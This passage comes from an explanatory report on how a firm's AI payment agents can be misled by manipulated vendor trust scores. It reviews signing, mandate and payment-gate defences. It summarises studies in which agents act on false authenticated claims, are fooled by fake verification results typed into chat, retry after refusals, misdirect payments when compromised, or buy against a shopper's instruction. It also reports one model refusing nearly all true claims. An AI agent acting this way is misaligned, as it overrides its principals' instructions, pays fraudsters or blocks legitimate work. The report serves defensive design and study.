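| 2 | $300 | Clerk | 78 |
| 3 | $300 | Clerk | 80 |
| 4 (fake) | $18,500 | Payment agent | 82 |
| 11 (eighth fake) | $18,500 | Payment agent | 96 |

The clerk finds nothing wrong with the first three invoices because the orders are genuine. From the fourth onwards, the score is high enough for the payment agent to pay, and the system counts each payment as evidence for a higher score. After eight fake invoices, the vendor has taken $148,000, and its score of 96 would qualify it for the $40,000 limit that the firm considered for vendors scoring 95 or more.

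Three small orders do little to distinguish fraudsters from honest vendors, because a patient fraudster delivers them too. In the earlier example, 18 of the 67 vendors below the cut-off were fraudulent. If all 67 complete three small orders, the scoring rule gives them an approval limit of $18,500, but the fraudulent share is still 27% and the limit should be $149. Even if half the fraudsters were detected on those orders, 9 of the remaining 58 vendors would be fraudulent and the limit should be about $260.

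A good score can also hide later evidence of fraud. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less often when the seller lies. They propose a penalty that allows for this:

loss of reputation = s × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and s sets the overall severity. The tolerance τ spares honest sellers who get a few mistaken complaints. With the paper's values of about 7.5% for τ and 3.6 for λ, a top-rated seller with a 10% complaint rate loses 4.6 times as much reputation as a seller with a reputation of 0 and the same complaint rate. Yang and colleagues assumed the loss of scrutiny behind λ and didn't measure it. The loss is greater at the invented firm, where nobody reviews a vendor's ordinary invoices once its score reaches 80.

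Fraud also takes time to surface. Dean Dorton's *ACFE's 2026 Report to the Nations Highlights Ongoing Fraud Risks for Organizations* summarises an Association of Certified Fraud Examiners study of 2,402 cases. The median scheme ran for 12 months, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, and a third lasted less than six months. The cases are workplace frauds, so fraud by outside vendors may follow a different pattern. Still, a firm that adds 2 points to a vendor's score as soon as it pays is probably rewarding many vendors before it can know whether they cheated.

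### Defences and what they cost honest newcomers

The simplest way to break the loop is to leave the firm's own approvals out of the score. An invoice would then count in a vendor's favour only after someone had independently confirmed the delivery. The firm would have to review more invoices. If the 49 honest vendors below the cut-off each send one invoice a month and never reach 80, reviewing all their invoices costs $23,520 a year. Two patient fraudsters who each collect $18,500 would cost the firm $37,000. The honest vendors would also wait longer for their money.

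The firm can also make trust grow more slowly. If a vendor gained 2 points per quarter instead of per invoice, it would need nine months to get from 74 to 80. A vendor that bills monthly would go through nine reviews in that time, costing the firm $360, and a fraudster would have to supply genuine goods throughout. The fraud may still be worthwhile if the goods are cheap signs and the reward is an $18,500 payment. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the cost of changing a score rise with the value it controls. For the invented firm, this would mean giving little credit for small orders when deciding on large invoices, alongside a cap on each vendor's total.

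Any such delay also applies to honest newcomers. If a dishonest vendor can easily return under a new name, any generosity the firm shows to unknown vendors also benefits the dishonest one. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* calls this an inherent social cost.

Evidence that the vendor doesn't control can shorten the wait. The firm can check the account with the bank and find past customers itself instead of calling the references a vendor supplies. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used other buyers' payments as evidence, drawing on 66 million payments by AI agents worth $6.1 million. It rated each seller through chains of payments that linked it to sellers a buyer already trusted. In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard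 method based on similarities between buyers. An excellent new seller with no links to a buyer's network would still have no rating.

A firm can also limit who may vouch for what. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested this on AI agents choosing between software packages. In each of 72 constructed pairs, one publisher's description contained a false claim about the rival package, such as that its developers had abandoned it. Two models chose that publisher's package in 131 of 144 decisions.

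The defence accepts a claim only if publishers are describing their own package or the platform has authorised them to make that kind of claim, so it doesn't need to check whether the claim is true. When software removed the sentences that broke this rule, it stopped 130 of the 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. The attack still worked all 72 times when one of the models was told who had written each description. On 13 other models, the attack succeeded in about half of decisions, and about 10% of those attacks still worked after the sentence was removed.

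These tests didn't involve vendor scores, and the rule would need to be stricter for them. It lets publishers say anything about their own products, but a vendor's false claims about itself are the invented firm's main problem. The firm could decide field by field whose word counts:

| Claim | Whose word counts |
|---|---|
| Services and prices offered | The vendor |
| Holder of the bank account | The bank |
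| Delivery of the goods or service | An employee at the site who did not place the order |
| Quality of past work | Customers the firm has found itself |

The third row would have mattered in the rack-inspection example, where the manager who ordered the inspections also confirmed them.

Strict limits can also block true reports. Louck and colleagues warn that their check would remove a genuine security warning about someone else's package unless the platform had authorised the warning's author. Similarly, the scoring agent might ignore a stranger who reports that a vendor took a deposit and disappeared. The firm could send such reports to a clerk without letting them change the score, but a rival could then file false reports to delay an honest vendor's payments, costing the firm $40 each time.

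## Does a signature or a verified identity make a score safe to act on?

A rule about which sources to trust is useful only if the firm can tell who supplied the information. A fraudster could write "account holder confirmed" in the vendor record under the bank's name, or change a stored score from 62 to 86. Digital signatures are the standard defence against both. The signer uses a secret key to compute a short code from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the message. If even one character has changed, the check fails.

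A signed score of 86 still leaves the invented firm with four questions, and the signature fully answers only the first two:

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Who sent the score? | The signature, provided nobody else has the key |
| Has anyone altered it since? | The signature |
| May the sender authorise this payment? | The firm's rules on who may approve what, with a signature to show who did |
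| Is the score right? | Evidence about the vendor |

It is easy to mistake a valid identity for authority to act. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, because it holds an access token that the shop accepts, a credential the shopper may have approved weeks earlier. The shop has the right account but never sees the instruction not to buy.

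The invented firm loses money on the fourth question. If forged accounts led the scoring agent to give the rack-inspection company an 86, the signature on that 86 is still valid.

### What signing the scores is worth

Suppose three fraudulent vendors a year get past the firm's cut-off. Two of them fooled the scoring agent, and an intruder raised the third one's score from 62 to 86 in the vendor record. With 934 vendors above the cut-off, the fraudulent share is 3 ÷ 934 and the approval limit should be about $12,450. If the scoring agent signs every score and ordinary software checks the signatures before payment, the altered score fails the check, but the other two vendors still get paid because their scores have valid signatures. With only those two getting through, the limit can go back up to about $18,660.

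The scoring agent has to sign the whole handoff record, including the vendor's name, bank account, date and permitted use. If it signs only "95", anyone can copy the number and its signature into another vendor's record. Signing the whole record also protects the verification status from tampering, but a signed entry under "Checked" shows only who made the entry, not whether the check was any good.

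### One signer or two of three?

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the third question, about authority, more exactly. Its example is a $100 expense reimbursement that nobody has really approved. The paper uses three graphs to describe the system that handles the reimbursement. The communication graph shows which agents can deliver messages to which others. The authorisation graph lists the groups of signers whose joint approval is enough for an action. The execution graph shows which agents can ask a tool to act, and whether the tool checks the approval first. An agent may appear in one graph and not another. For instance, it might forward a signed approval without having the right to sign one.

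From the authorisation graph they derive the authority cut, which is the size of the smallest group able to authorise an action:

κ = min |Q|

Here Q is any group of signers whose signatures are enough for approval, and |Q| is its size. If one signer can approve the $100, κ is 1, and an attacker who controls that signer can produce a valid approval for a false claim. If the rule requires any two of three signers, κ is 2, and an attacker who controls only one signer cannot produce a valid approval.

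The cut gives the number of signers an attacker needs but not how likely the attacker is to get them. If each signer independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, a single-signer rule fails 5% of the time, a two-of-three rule fails 0.725% of the time, and a rule that requires two particular signers fails 0.25% of the time. The last two rules have the same cut, but two-of-three fails more often because an attacker can use any of three pairs. Its advantage is that the firm can still pay when one signer is away.

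Zhu and colleagues say the cut assumes that each signer controls its own key, that honest signers don't sign false claims they have no support for, and that the software that checks the signatures is sound. The second assumption is the weak one for the invented firm. Suppose the firm requires two signatures from among the scoring agent, a checking agent and a clerk. If the checking agent signs because it has seen the score of 86, a vendor needs to deceive only the scoring agent to get both signatures, even though the cut is nominally 2.

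### How agents respond to a verified sender

The same researchers tested whether proof of who sent a claim changes what an agent does. They built each task as a pair of "worlds". The agent reads the same claim in both, such as "the expense is approved", but the claim is true in only one, and the agent can't see which world it is in. It can take the protected action (such as paying the money), take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

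An experiment with 24 tasks compared unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated sender with delegated authority. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super, gave valid results. When false claims came from the authenticated sender, Claude chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. The increases were similar for true claims, so the models relied more on the claims without getting better at telling true from false.

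They could not have improved, because the text was identical in both worlds. Whether the extra reliance is a mistake depends on how often authenticated claims are true in practice. If nearly all of a firm's signed approvals are genuine, it is reasonable to act on them more readily. But a signature that appears on every score can't separate the 931 honest vendors above the invented firm's cut-off from the two fraudulent ones.

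The first experiment combined a verified identity with delegated authority, so it can't show which of them mattered. A later one with 60 tasks varied what came with the claim and granted no authority. These are the shares of false claims on which each model chose the protected action:

| What came with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 0% | 50% | 98% |
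| Authoritative wording | 0% | 50% | 98% |
| A verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| A source that was out of date or out of scope | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Extra details that gave no authority | 0% | 83% | 95% |

A verified identity did not make any model more willing to act. Nemotron stopped acting altogether when the identity was verified, whether the claim was true or false, but it acted more often when the claim included irrelevant details. Claude never chose the protected action, even when the claim was true, and Llama nearly always chose it unless the source was out of date or out of scope. The models differed so much that a firm can't predict how its payment agent will treat a signed score, so it should test the agent with and without the signature.

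Stricter signing rules had mixed effects too. With a single-signer rule and one compromised signer, Claude chose the protected action on 40% of false claims. Under a two-of-three rule, it did so on none with one compromised signer and on 3% with two. But it also acted on only 0.8% of true claims under that rule, so it was refusing nearly all claims, whether true or false. Nemotron requested the action on 40% of false claims under the two-of-three rule even when no signer was compromised and no valid approval could exist. A separate test showed that software at the payment tool can block such requests.

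One result matches the theory exactly. None of the false claims led to the action when too few signers were compromised, and all of them did when enough were. But the result comes only from Llama, because Claude and Nemotron failed a preliminary test that required models to behave in an expected way. That test could screen out cautious models. The result also doesn't show that Llama is cautious in general, since it acted on 98% of unsigned claims in the other experiment. All the tasks were synthetic, and Zhu and colleagues discarded a planned test of the whole chain because intermediate agents broke the message format.

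In their tests of message routes, valid proofs of approval survived in at least 97.5% of cases when intermediate agents could rewrite the message, but the text around them changed. Switching from one route to another cut the share of false claims that led to a completed action by 33 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Claude, but raised it by 7 for Llama. Changing the route had no large effect when the final message stayed the same. So the invented firm can't rely on a signed record alone if another model's summary of the record also reaches the payment agent.

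### Tying a claim to a logged action

An agent that signs with its own key can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages, in which a claim comes with evidence that the sending agent could not have written. Suppose one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order and claims that Alice, a member of staff, approved refunds of up to $200 for it. The protocol works like this:

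1. Before the sending agent uses a tool, it submits the request to a separate signing service, which holds all the keys. The service allows the request, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision in a log that the agent can't write to.
2. A separate program runs the tool and reports the result to the service. If the agent runs the tool itself, the service marks the result as the agent's own report.
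3. The agent writes its message and attaches the log records that support each claim. The service signs the whole package.
4. The receiver checks the signature, confirms that the message is addressed to it and is not a repeat, and checks that the attached records really are in the log.
5. The receiver's software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report can't be proven.

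The fourth step doesn't require the whole log. The service computes a short fingerprint of each record, combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeats this with the results until one fingerprint is left, and signs it. To show that a record belongs to a log of a million records, the sender needs only about 20 fingerprints, because log₂ 1,000,000 is just under 20. Changing any record would change the final fingerprint.

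The main gain over a plain signature is that each claim has to match a record of an event. A match can still be misleading, because an agent chooses the names of its own tool calls. It could name a request to read a file "refund-81-approved" and get Alice to approve the reading. An early draft of the protocol would have accepted that approval as proof that she had approved the refund. The current version also requires the records of what Alice was asked and of the tool involved. In testing, a receiver also accepted Alice's approval of a $5 refund in support of a request for $50, so Ghosh added a check that the approval covers the request in the message.

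Under the protocol, Alice can also give approval by granting the agent authority within limits, such as a maximum of $200, one order number and one hour. If she allows it, the agent may pass the grant to another agent, but only with the same or tighter limits.

In a test with 926 messages, 712 of which were lies, a receiver that checked only the signing service's signature accepted 643 of the lies. With the full protocol, the receiver accepted 10 lies, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. All 10 relied on stale evidence. In five, software tests had passed but failed after a later code change, and in the other five, the agent had since overwritten the file it cited. An out-of-date vendor score could mislead the invented firm in the same way.

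Of 83 honest messages, the receiver accepted 69 outright, marked 12 as partly unproven and rejected 2. But Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the kinds of lies and ran the test on one computer. The lies also concerned events that a log can record, so the 1.4% acceptance rate for lies can't be used to estimate how many bad vendor scores would get through.

### What a log can't show about a score of 86

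The protocol supports four types of claim: that a set of software tests passed, that a named person approved a tool call, that a program connected to a particular internet host, and that it wrote a file with particular contents. None of them covers a judgement. At most, the scoring agent could prove that it connected to the company register and wrote a file containing "86". It could prove both even if it had read another company's entry by mistake.

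A developer who adds a claim type needs an exact rule for when a claim of that type counts as proven. They could probably write one for "the scoring program returned 86 when given these documents", which would expose an agent that made up a score or reported a check it never ran. But there is no such rule for "86 is the right score", because that depends on whether the vendor will cheat.

The sender also chooses which records to attach, so the protocol can't prove that something did not happen. Even with a claim type for scores, the agent scoring the vendor that switched between 82 and 55 could attach the record of a run that returned 82 and leave out the others. Ghosh has designed an extension that would make the sender include every later record from the same session. This would reveal a 55 that came after the 82, but not one that came before it. The firm's own software should therefore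 do the repeated runs and keep all the results.

The firm must also trust the signing service, because anyone who controls it can forge messages, approvals and log records. Ghosh recommends running it separately from the agents. A small service with a few fixed functions is easier to protect than a language model that reads vendors' documents, but it becomes the most valuable target in the pipeline for attackers.

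### Signed mandates for purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles authority to spend through mandates, which are signed records of what a user has allowed a shopping agent to do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy the items in the basket, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them.

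If the user is present, the user sees the final basket and approves both mandates. If not, the user approves limits in advance. Suppose a manager at the invented firm wants an agent to buy safety signs for no more than $300:

1. The manager approves "open" mandates that set out the limits and name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The screen where the manager does this must not depend on a language model.
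2. The agent chooses the signs, and the seller signs a record of the items and the price.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase. Each contains a fingerprint of the seller's record, so neither works for a different basket.
4. The seller checks the checkout mandate against the manager's limits, and the provider of the payment credentials checks the payment mandate. Both must use ordinary software for this, even if they use language models elsewhere.
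5. The agent gets signed receipts, which both sides can later use as evidence in a dispute.

AP2 is therefore much better than a reusable access token for checking an agent's authority. In the shirt example, an AP2 seller would have looked for a mandate to buy the shirt and found none. The current version doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its authority to another, which limits its use in a pipeline.

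Ghosh's test of 712 lies included a model of AP2 built from its specification. The model caught 208 lies, nearly all about grants or approvals, but it caught 63 of those only because values were missing from the test data. It caught none of the 450 lies about tests, internet connections and files, because mandates don't contain evidence about those things.

### What shapes a purchase before anyone signs it

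*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) concludes that mandates protect a transaction's data after signing but not the information that shaped the transaction beforehand, such as product listings, tool results and messages from other agents. For a payment agent, a vendor's trust score is part of this unprotected information. If the information is misleading, a purchase can have valid signatures throughout and still not be what the user wanted. The researchers demonstrated this on their own test system because no complete public AP2 deployment was available. The demonstrations show that the problem can occur, but not how common it would be.

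AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text take control of an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage. According to the document, checking those limits strictly caps the possible loss even if an agent chooses badly. The specification doesn't cover how an agent works out what its user wants.

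This is a good defence for the safety signs, where a misled agent can waste at most $300. It is weaker when the limit depends on a score. In the earlier example where 60% of fraudulent vendors reached the cut-off, the hypothetical firm lost $222,000 on 12 invoices. Valid mandates for all 12 would not have reduced the loss, because each invoice was within the $18,500 limit.

The designers of AP2 have revised it once in response to known weaknesses. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examined ways to reuse a mandate or attach it to the wrong transaction. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences against reuse and an option to pay when the user is absent. Aviv and colleagues studied version 0.2, so the gap they describe remained after the revision. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards,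 when it released that version. The card-standards body EMVCo is also developing a way for the companies involved in a payment to find out what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, so a firm could in principle add a minimum trust score to its mandates. The software checking the mandate would confirm that the scoring agent had signed the inspection company's score of 86 and that this was above the minimum of 80. It would still allow the $18,000 payment if the inspections were fake.

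## How can the payment system limit the cost of a wrong score?

The hypothetical firm can limit the loss from a wrong score with rules that apply however good the score is, such as a cap on how much any new vendor can receive. A payment gate can enforce these rules because no agent can overrule it.

### Why the gate sits outside the agents

Enforcing the rules in a gate is safer than writing them into the payment agent's instructions, because the agent also reads invoices and emails from outsiders, and hidden instructions in one of those could override the rules. The gate takes the payee and amount from the agent's request, looks up the vendor's bank account, score and past payments in the firm's own records, and compares them with the rules. It never interprets the invoices or emails. This only works if every payment has to go through the gate and no agent has the bank credentials or can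 edit the rules.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much difference a gate makes by giving four models invalid proofs of approval on 48 tasks. Nemotron 3 Super requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The gate released none of the requested actions, which was certain in advance because the researchers had programmed it to reject every invalid proof. The gap between the models is more informative, and a firm with a gate doesn't have to worry about that gap for this kind of error.

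A gate still can't detect a false claim that comes with a valid proof, for example when an attacker controls enough signers to reach the authority cut. A wrong score of 86 from an uncompromised scoring agent would pass the same way.

### What happened when people attacked a payment agent

A larger test used attacks that people wrote to win money. APort Technologies, which develops a payment gate, ran a public contest in 2026 with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into paying the wrong recipient. The company's founder, Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed 4,371 of these attacks against 14 models, with and without the gate. The contest had five levels, each with its own payment policy:

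| Level | Who the agent may pay | Largest payment | Runs in which a model without the gate requested a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three approved recipients | $2,500 | 3.0% |
| 3 | One approved recipient, with a daily cap | $500 | 0.1% |
| 4 | One approved recipient, with caps and an audit code | $1,000 | 79.4% |
| 5 | Nobody | None | 25.3% |

A request in this table isn't necessarily a mistake. At Level 4, the agent had instructions to make documented payments to the approved recipient, and nearly all the requests were for payments to that recipient. At Level 5, the model had instructions to call the payment tool and was told that a guard would intercept the call.

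Uchibeke therefore warns against pooling the levels. Across Levels 2 to 4, the models requested payments in 37.1% of runs, but Level 4 accounted for 97.2% of those requests, so the average mostly reflects how many Level 4 attacks were included. Adding Level 5 would distort the count of wrongful payments even more, because it had 38 times as many as the other three levels together. Comparing the levels also can't establish which policy works best, because each attack was replayed only at the level its author had faced.

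Levels 2 to 4 give the fairest comparison, because their policies allow some recipients and forbid others. Money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the gate and in none of the 69,297 runs with it, although 25,370 of the runs with the gate included a successful payment. The gate blocked 187 of 25,640 payment requests, 148 because of the recipient and the rest because of the amount, a limit or a missing audit code.

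The attacks came from 790 sessions, and attacks from the same session tend to be alike. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.38% of sessions. One session accounted for 67 of the 140 failures without the gate.

The attackers caused 111 of the failures by typing a fake result into the chat, formatted as if the bank's verification tool had already approved the recipient. This worked at least once on seven of the 14 models. It never worked with the gate, because the gate checks the recipient against the approved list and ignores the conversation. A forged "account holder confirmed" in an email to the invented firm would fail for the same reason, provided the gate reads the bank account from a protected record.

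These results are good evidence that a gate can stop payments to substitute recipients, which the fraud detectors in *Agentic Commerce Bench* mostly missed. They provide little evidence about vendors that don't deserve their scores, because a fraudulent vendor with a score of 86 is already an approved recipient. The median check took 53 milliseconds, so the delay is not a serious problem. How often the gate would wrongly block payments is unknown, because Uchibeke replayed attacks but no ordinary business requests.

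### Separate permissions and a second channel

A gate that relies on false records can make the wrong decision. *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, part of a risk framework from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, includes a scenario in which a compromised fraud-detection agent gives false clearances to a payment agent. The damage would be greater if the compromised agent could also change bank accounts or release money.

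The invented firm can divide these powers among three agents. The scoring agent can write scores but not bank details, a vendor-records agent can write bank details but not scores, and the payment agent can read both and request payments. An attacker who controls the payment agent then can't raise a vendor's score to 86 or redirect its payments to another account. The firm has to enforce this with separate logins, because agents that share a login have the same powers whatever their instructions say. Separation slows some work, since correcting a vendor's record may take two agents or a clerk. It also doesn't protect against the scoring agent's own mistakes.

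Confirming bank details through another channel protects against an attacker who has taken over a vendor's email account. A clerk calls the vendor on a number from an independent directory or the original contract, never one from the email that asks for the change. If each call costs $10, calling all 933 vendors that reach the cut-off would cost $9,330 a year, about half the amount of one fake inspection invoice. Each later change of account would need another call. *Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) also lists new payees and changed destinations among the reasons to require an extra human approval.

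If the rack-inspection company is a sham with a real account in its own name, the call wouldn't catch it, because someone would answer and confirm the details.

### How much can one vendor take?

Exposure is the most the firm can lose on a vendor before someone finds the mistake. It depends on both the approval limit for each invoice and the number of invoices the firm could pay in that time. If the rack-inspection company bills $18,000 a month for fake inspections and the firm discovers this after four payments, it has lost $72,000, even though every invoice was below the $18,500 limit.

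Suppose the gate also caps automatic payments to each new vendor at $25,000 over the same four months. The first $18,000 invoice is paid automatically. The second would bring the total to $36,000, so the gate sends it to a clerk. If the clerk discovers the fraud, the firm has lost $18,000 instead of $72,000. A vendor that knew about the cap could take the full $25,000 by sending two invoices for $12,500, so the firm's exposure is $25,000 per new vendor.

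The cap should cover at least the time it usually takes to discover a fraud. If it reset every month, all four invoices would pass and the firm would lose $72,000. Linked vendors, such as those with the same owner or bank account, should share one cap. Otherwise, a fraudster could get another $25,000 by registering another company.

The cap adds reviews for honest vendors with large bills. In the worst case, all 931 honest vendors above the cut-off reach the cap and each needs one review before a clerk raises it, which costs $37,240 in total. If both fraudulent vendors behave like the inspection company, the cap saves $108,000.

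The rule behind the approval limit can also help set the cap. A $40 review of a vendor's first invoice could prevent all the losses a fraudulent vendor would cause. If a fraudster would take the full cap, the cap should therefore be no more than c ÷ p, or about $18,660. A $25,000 cap is a little high by this measure, because the firm would accept an average loss of about $54 per vendor to avoid spending $40 on a review.

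### Reserving the money before paying it

A cap can fail if invoices arrive together. Suppose the inspection company submits all four at once. Four copies of the gate's software each look up the vendor's total, find $0 and approve a payment, so the firm loses $72,000 despite its $25,000 cap.

Blackburn and colleagues, who are executives at the identity and payments company ChainIT, describe a design that prevents this. Applied to the first $18,000 invoice, it would work as follows:

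1. The firm's software confirms that the payment meets every rule and that any extra approvals are complete.
2. It reserves $18,000 of the vendor's $25,000 allowance in a single step that no other request can interrupt. A second request now finds only $7,000 left.
3. It computes a fingerprint of the payment, covering details such as the payer, the payee, the destination account, the amount and the currency. It then issues a short-lived authorisation for that fingerprint.
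4. The payment system recomputes the fingerprint, checks that the authorisation is unused, marks it as used and sends the money.

If anyone changes the account or the amount after the third step, the fingerprints no longer match and the payment fails. Single use also matters when software repeats a request. If the bank pays the invoice but its reply gets lost, and the payment agent's software automatically tries again, a reusable authorisation lets the vendor be paid twice, for a total of $36,000. The firm must also link each authorisation to an invoice number, or the agent could obtain a second one for the same bill.

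The agent never holds the bank credentials in this design. It can gather evidence and propose a payment, and the fixed software determines whether the payment is made. One drawback is that every payment route must use a shared record. Another is that a reservation that lasts too long can block an honest vendor's next invoice. Blackburn and colleagues give no measurements and list several parts of the design as still in development or only proposed.

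### Expiry dates, delays and automatic stops

*Provable Compliance* also includes a rule for old evidence. Evidence is fresh enough if

current time − time of observation ≤ maximum age.

The maximum age of evidence depends on the kind of evidence and the risk of the payment. A company's registration might be valid for a year and its bank details for a month. Events such as a change of ownership or an updated sanctions list cancel the evidence early. If a source is unavailable, the system applies a rule agreed in advance, such as holding the payment, and doesn't assume that the old result is still valid.

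Under the six-month expiry in the sample handoff record, the inspection company's March score would not cover its October invoice. The scoring agent would have to score the company again and might find that it had since been dissolved. If the company submitted the same forged accounts, however, it would probably get another 86. Renewal also creates false alarms. If 5% of the 931 honest vendors fell below the cut-off at each renewal, about 47 would need a review of their next invoice, at a total cost of $1,880.

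Delaying the release of a payment gives the firm time to learn of a problem while it can still cancel. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how short that time can be. With one service from the payments company Plaid, a payment can't be cancelled once it goes to the bank network. An audit of the City University of New York found that a $544 payment went out twice because someone cashed the original cheque before the university had stopped it.

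A delay is worthwhile only if someone is likely to notice the fraud during it. Suppose a five-day wait exposes a quarter of frauds. On an $18,000 invoice from a vendor above the cut-off, the average loss without the wait is about $39, so the wait saves less than $10. If the wait also makes the firm miss a 1% early-payment discount, it costs $180. It would then pay for itself only if p, the chance of fraud, were above 4%. The firm should therefore reserve delays for riskier cases, perhaps including the first payment after a change of bank account.

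An automatic stop suspends all payments without review when something looks wrong. It covers cases that the $25,000 cap misses, such as the earlier example in which 12 of the 20 fraudulent vendors passed and took $18,500 each on a single invoice, for a total of $222,000.

Suppose the firm stops automatic payments after five confirmed frauds in a year. If the usual 10% of the 20 fraudulent vendors pass, chance alone would trigger the stop in roughly one year in 20. If 60% pass, the stop would almost certainly be triggered, and it could reduce the firm's loss from $222,000 to $92,500. These figures assume that the firm discovers each fraud before it pays the next fraudulent vendor. If discovery takes months, the firm may already have paid all 12 that passed.

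Refused payments give a faster signal. At Level 5 of APort Vault, the gate refused 9,385 payment calls in 4,960 runs, so models often tried again after a refusal. When Zhu and colleagues gave agents the correct records after a refusal, the agents chose a safe step in all 257 responses instead of persisting. The invented firm could include the relevant record in each refusal and suspend an agent that keeps asking. Suspending agents too readily would delay payments to honest vendors and leave the clerks with a backlog.

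### Limiting changes of payee

A firm sometimes needs to let an agent correct payment details when nobody is available to approve the change. Zheng and colleagues study how much a compromised agent could then misdirect, using a batch of four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The firm approves the original recipient and one replacement for each payment, and allows at most one replacement in the whole batch.

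Suppose the firm has decided to replace the recipient of the 12-unit payment. The payments are due, but the gate can't yet confirm which version of the batch is current, so it has to accept any version the firm approved in advance.

One possible control is a cap on the total sent to replacement recipients. The cap must be at least 12 units, or the gate would block the correct version. A compromised agent can still send the 12-unit payment to the old recipient and all three 4-unit payments to replacements. The payments to replacements total exactly 12 units, so the gate allows them, and all 24 units go to the wrong recipients.

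The other control is a quota of one replacement, whatever its size. The agent can still send the 12 units to the old recipient, but it can misdirect only one of the 4-unit payments:

| Control | 12-unit payment | 4-unit payments sent to the wrong recipient | Total misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements may total 12 units | Old recipient | Three | 24 |
| One replacement allowed | Old recipient | One | 16 |

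No gate with the same information can do better than 16 without blocking a legitimate batch. The firm approved a version of the batch in which one 4-unit payment goes to a different recipient, and the gate has no evidence that the firm chose another version.

For larger batches, let q be the number of replacements allowed and H the sum of the q largest payments. With the quota, the worst loss is H plus the next q largest payments. With the amount cap, it is H plus the largest total, up to H, that the remaining payments can form. The quota lowers the worst loss when many small payments fit under the amount cap. The two controls give the same worst loss if all the payments are the same size or q is at least half the number of payments.

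In the four-payment example, the quota cuts the worst loss by a third, from 24 to 16. Zheng and colleagues prove that this is the largest possible reduction when a quarter of the payments can be replaced. In batches of 16 to 64 payments with a quarter replaceable, the reduction was 16.2% to 16.9% with simulated transaction amounts from IBM and 10.1% to 12.5% with amounts from a set of test scenarios. With only one replacement allowed, the reduction was 2.7% in those scenarios' original payment sequences and 1.3% in a batch of 64 payments with the IBM amounts.

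These are reductions in the worst possible loss, before any money is recovered. They don't measure how often agents get compromised. The proof assumes that the gate and its counters are secure, that the firm has listed every legitimate version of the batch, and that all of them look equally valid when the payments are due. A compromised agent could also use up the quota first and so block the honest correction.

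The invented firm should have the gate check the current version whenever the deadline allows, because this reduces the misdirected amount to zero. ActWithin doesn't address whether a vendor deserves its score. The firm would use it mainly to limit how many bank accounts an agent can change in one batch of payments.

### Recalling a bad score

Suppose that in August an auditor finds the scoring agent's mistake from March, when it matched the rack-inspection company to another firm's register entry. The company has received four payments of $18,000, and a fifth invoice is waiting. Correcting the score in the vendor record will affect future decisions, but the firm also has to find the ones that relied on the old score. It could do so in this order:

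1. Mark the March score as withdrawn, with the date and the reason, but don't delete it. The gate now refuses any payment that depends on it.
2. Search the payment log for every decision that used the score.
3. Hold the fifth invoice and ask the bank whether it can still return any of the earlier payments.
4. Look for anything else based on the score, such as a higher spending limit or points that the vendor earned from its four payments.
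5. Score the company again from the right register entry, then have a clerk review each decision from steps 2 to 4.
6. Check whether the same fault affected other vendors.

The second step requires each payment record to include an identifier for the score used. If the log contains only "86", the firm can't distinguish the March score from a later 86 that the company may have earned properly. A payment agent might also keep using a copy of the old score in its memory after the score is withdrawn, so the gate should read the current score itself rather than accept the agent's version.

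Blackburn and colleagues propose a similar search for when a piece of evidence changes. Their system would identify the people, agents, transactions and authorisations that depend on that evidence and restrict only those, unless a rule requires a wider stop. New records would link to the old ones without overwriting them, so an auditor could see both the original decision and the reason for reversing it.

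A recall's scope should depend on the fault. A forged document may affect one vendor, while a bug in how the scoring agent searches the register could affect every vendor scored using that search. If 300 vendors were affected and each had one invoice waiting, reviewing the invoices would cost $12,000 and delay payment to many honest companies. The recall would stop the inspection company's fifth payment but might not recover the $72,000 already paid.

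### Which of the recommended controls have been tested?

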